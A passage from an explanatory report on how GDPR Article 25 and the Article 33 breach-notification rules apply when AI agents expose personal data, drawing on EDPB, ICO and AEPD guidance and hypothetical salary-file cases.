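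### Does an agent's call count as "the individual's intervention"?

Article 25(2) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) favours closed defaults. It requires that, by default, personal data do not become accessible to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention". This may not settle the matter, because an agent's request might look like an intervention when somebody asked the agent to act.

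The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up mainly of the EU's national data protection authorities, interprets the article in a way that mostly rules this out. According to its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), the person who must have the chance to intervene is the data subject, the person the data are about. If a payroll analyst's agent publishes a salary file, the data subjects are the employees in the file. Neither the agent's call nor the analyst's instruction counts as their intervention, and the same would be true if the analyst had published the file herself.

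The answer is less clear when users ask an agent to handle their own data. Suppose a job applicant tells a recruitment site's agent to "send my CV to suitable employers", and the agent puts the CV on a public page and sends out the link. She asked for the task but had no chance to decide whether to publish the CV. The EDPB gives consent requests and privacy settings as examples of how a person might intervene, and both let the person decide directly about public access. Her general instruction would probably not be enough, but approving a prompt reading "anyone on the internet will be able to read this" might be.

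No data protection authority appears to have ruled on this point. The closest guidance, the Spanish authority AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), warns against letting agents give consent automatically "without some kind of control". That passage concerns consent to further uses of personal data, so it only suggests how the AEPD might treat an agent's decision to publish.

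The phrase "an indefinite number" also limits the rule. It fits a public repository, and probably a link that works for anyone, but is hard to apply to a folder with 40 named readers. However, Article 25(2) also requires, more broadly, that default processing be limited to what each purpose needs, including who can access the data. A company whose default settings open salary files to 38 colleagues who don't need them could break that requirement without making the files public.

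Article 25 of the GDPR gives less support for changing how cloud services work than it seems to, because it binds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A cloud service that stores files for a business customer is usually a "processor", which handles data on the controller's behalf. The EDPB notes that Article 25 doesn't directly address processors or software producers, and the GDPR only encourages producers to take data protection into account. The duty therefore falls on the customer. According to the EDPB, the customer must assess the risks of software it buys and switch off functions that are incompatible with its purposes. A company that keeps an organisation-wide default for new Drive files is accountable for that choice.

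The customer's duty also changes as products improve, because controllers have to keep up with the measures available on the market. Once GitHub let its command-line tool attach screenshots directly to a pull request, a company had less excuse for letting its agents use the public-repository workaround. The provider of a consumer product such as Muse may itself be the controller of some of the data, and Article 25 would then apply to it directly.

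### The case for the organisation that deploys the agent

A cloud service can't determine whether a salary file belongs in the team folder, because that depends on the task and on what the data are for. The organisation using the agent is in the best position to know both, and it also chose to give the agent access to its files.

Regulators have largely taken this view. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents in January 2026. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO writes that agents are not legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors, and that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information. Developers and deployers may not fully control what an agent does, but they decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept.

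The ICO also considers it unsuitable to make end users solely responsible for governing agents, because members of the public are unlikely to have the knowledge to do this. It expects suppliers to make sure their systems suit their intended customers and tasks.

The AEPD notes that an agent allowed to send information by email or file transfer can affect the confidentiality of personal data. It recommends checking the parameters of tool calls and requiring human approval before irreversible or high-impact actions. It also warns against shifting all responsibility to the user or to the person supervising the agent. A supervisor needs time, training, authority to intervene and information about the consequences of the decision. By that standard, an approval prompt that shows two identifiers hardly counts as supervision, and a company couldn't rely on it to blame the employee who approved the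 request.

The AEPD's suggested "Rule of 2" would miss much of the problem. Under this rule, an agent needs further safeguards if it processes uncontrolled input, can access sensitive information and can act automatically. An agent that tidies a company's own files may read only trusted material, so it could expose salaries without breaking the rule. The AEPD itself describes the rule as a minimum focused on cybersecurity.

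The table shows the usual roles when a business uses an agent with a cloud file service. The actual roles depend on the contracts and on who makes the decisions, and the ICO warns that they can be difficult to determine across an agent's supply chain.

| Party | Usual role under the GDPR | Knows what the file is for | Knows who would gain access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation that deploys the agent | Controller | Yes | Only if it looks up the permissions |
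| Employee who gives the instruction | Acts for the controller | Usually | Rarely |
| Developer that hosts the agent | Processor | Partly, from the task and the files | Only as far as the service reveals it |
| Developer that only supplies the software | Producer | No | No, but its software can ask the service |
| Cloud service | Processor | No | Yes, except for people who reach the file through another app or agent |

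No party has both pieces of information by default, and Google and Microsoft make the missing piece harder to get by leaving some permission details out of their replies. There can be good reasons to withhold these details, because a list of a folder's readers is itself personal data. But a service could return the number of new readers, or whether the change would add anyone outside the payroll group, without listing names.

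It would be unfair to blame a developer for failing to compare lists that the service won't provide, but the developer does decide whether to let the agent move the file anyway. The agent could stop instead, as OpenClaw does by refusing to send a file when it can't look up a chat's participants. The most workable arrangement is probably for the organisation to set the rules, the service to report the change in access, and the agent's software to stop when the change is unknown or breaks those rules. The user would then be responsible for a clear instruction to publish something, but not for folder permissions that nobody showed them.

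An organisation can restrict sharing itself without waiting for the service to change. According to Malwarebytes, the data-labelling company Scale AI had left 85 Google Docs containing training material for Meta, Google and xAI editable by anyone with a link. Scale AI later disabled public sharing of its managed documents. That kind of limit should stop an agent as well as an employee, provided the agent works through the company's accounts.

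### When an accidental disclosure is a data breach

If prevention fails, the GDPR may require the organisation to report what happened. The definition of a personal data breach in Article 4(12) includes a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful disclosure of personal data, so an incident can qualify even if no attacker was involved.

It is hard to tell whether a "breach of security" has occurred when every system worked as designed. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)*, a practitioner's guide, explains that using personal data without a legal basis infringes the GDPR but isn't necessarily a breach, because there may have been no security incident. A company could argue that its agent had permission to move the salary file and that only people on the folder's access list could open it.

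That argument is probably too narrow. Security under the GDPR includes an organisation's own rules about who may see data, and authorities commonly treat an email sent to the wrong people as a breach even though the email system worked correctly. Putting a salary file in the wrong folder is much the same mistake. The argument is stronger if the company had never decided who could read the file, because it is then harder to say the new readers were unauthorised. The company may still have broken Article 25 by failing to decide.

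Under Article 33, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, a controller that learns of a breach must report it to its data protection authority promptly, and within 72 hours if feasible. A later notice must explain the delay. The controller doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected, according to Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 33 by extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring notice only when the risk is high.

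Suppose an agent moves the twelve salary files at 5 p.m. on Friday, and a colleague tells the IT department at 9 a.m. on Monday that she can read them. If the company becomes aware at that moment, the 72 hours end at 9 a.m. on Thursday. They could conceivably start earlier if the agent's log recorded 38 new readers on Friday. Article 33 doesn't deal with agents, and since an agent isn't a legal entity, an unread log entry probably doesn't make the company aware. If a monitoring alert reached an employee on Friday, it would be much harder to argue that the company was unaware.

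Whether the company then has to notify anyone depends on the risk. If access records show that nobody opened the files before someone moved them back, it may not have to, but it still has to document the breach. Without such records, it can say only that it has no evidence of misuse, as Ateam did after more than six years of open access.

Article 33 also requires processors to tell the controller about a breach without undue delay once they become aware of it. A developer that hosts an agent might discover from its own monitoring that the agent had published a customer's files, and would then have to tell the customer. A cloud service that regards inherited access as intended behaviour would presumably see no breach to report, so the controller would have to find the exposure itself or hear about it from someone who could read the files.
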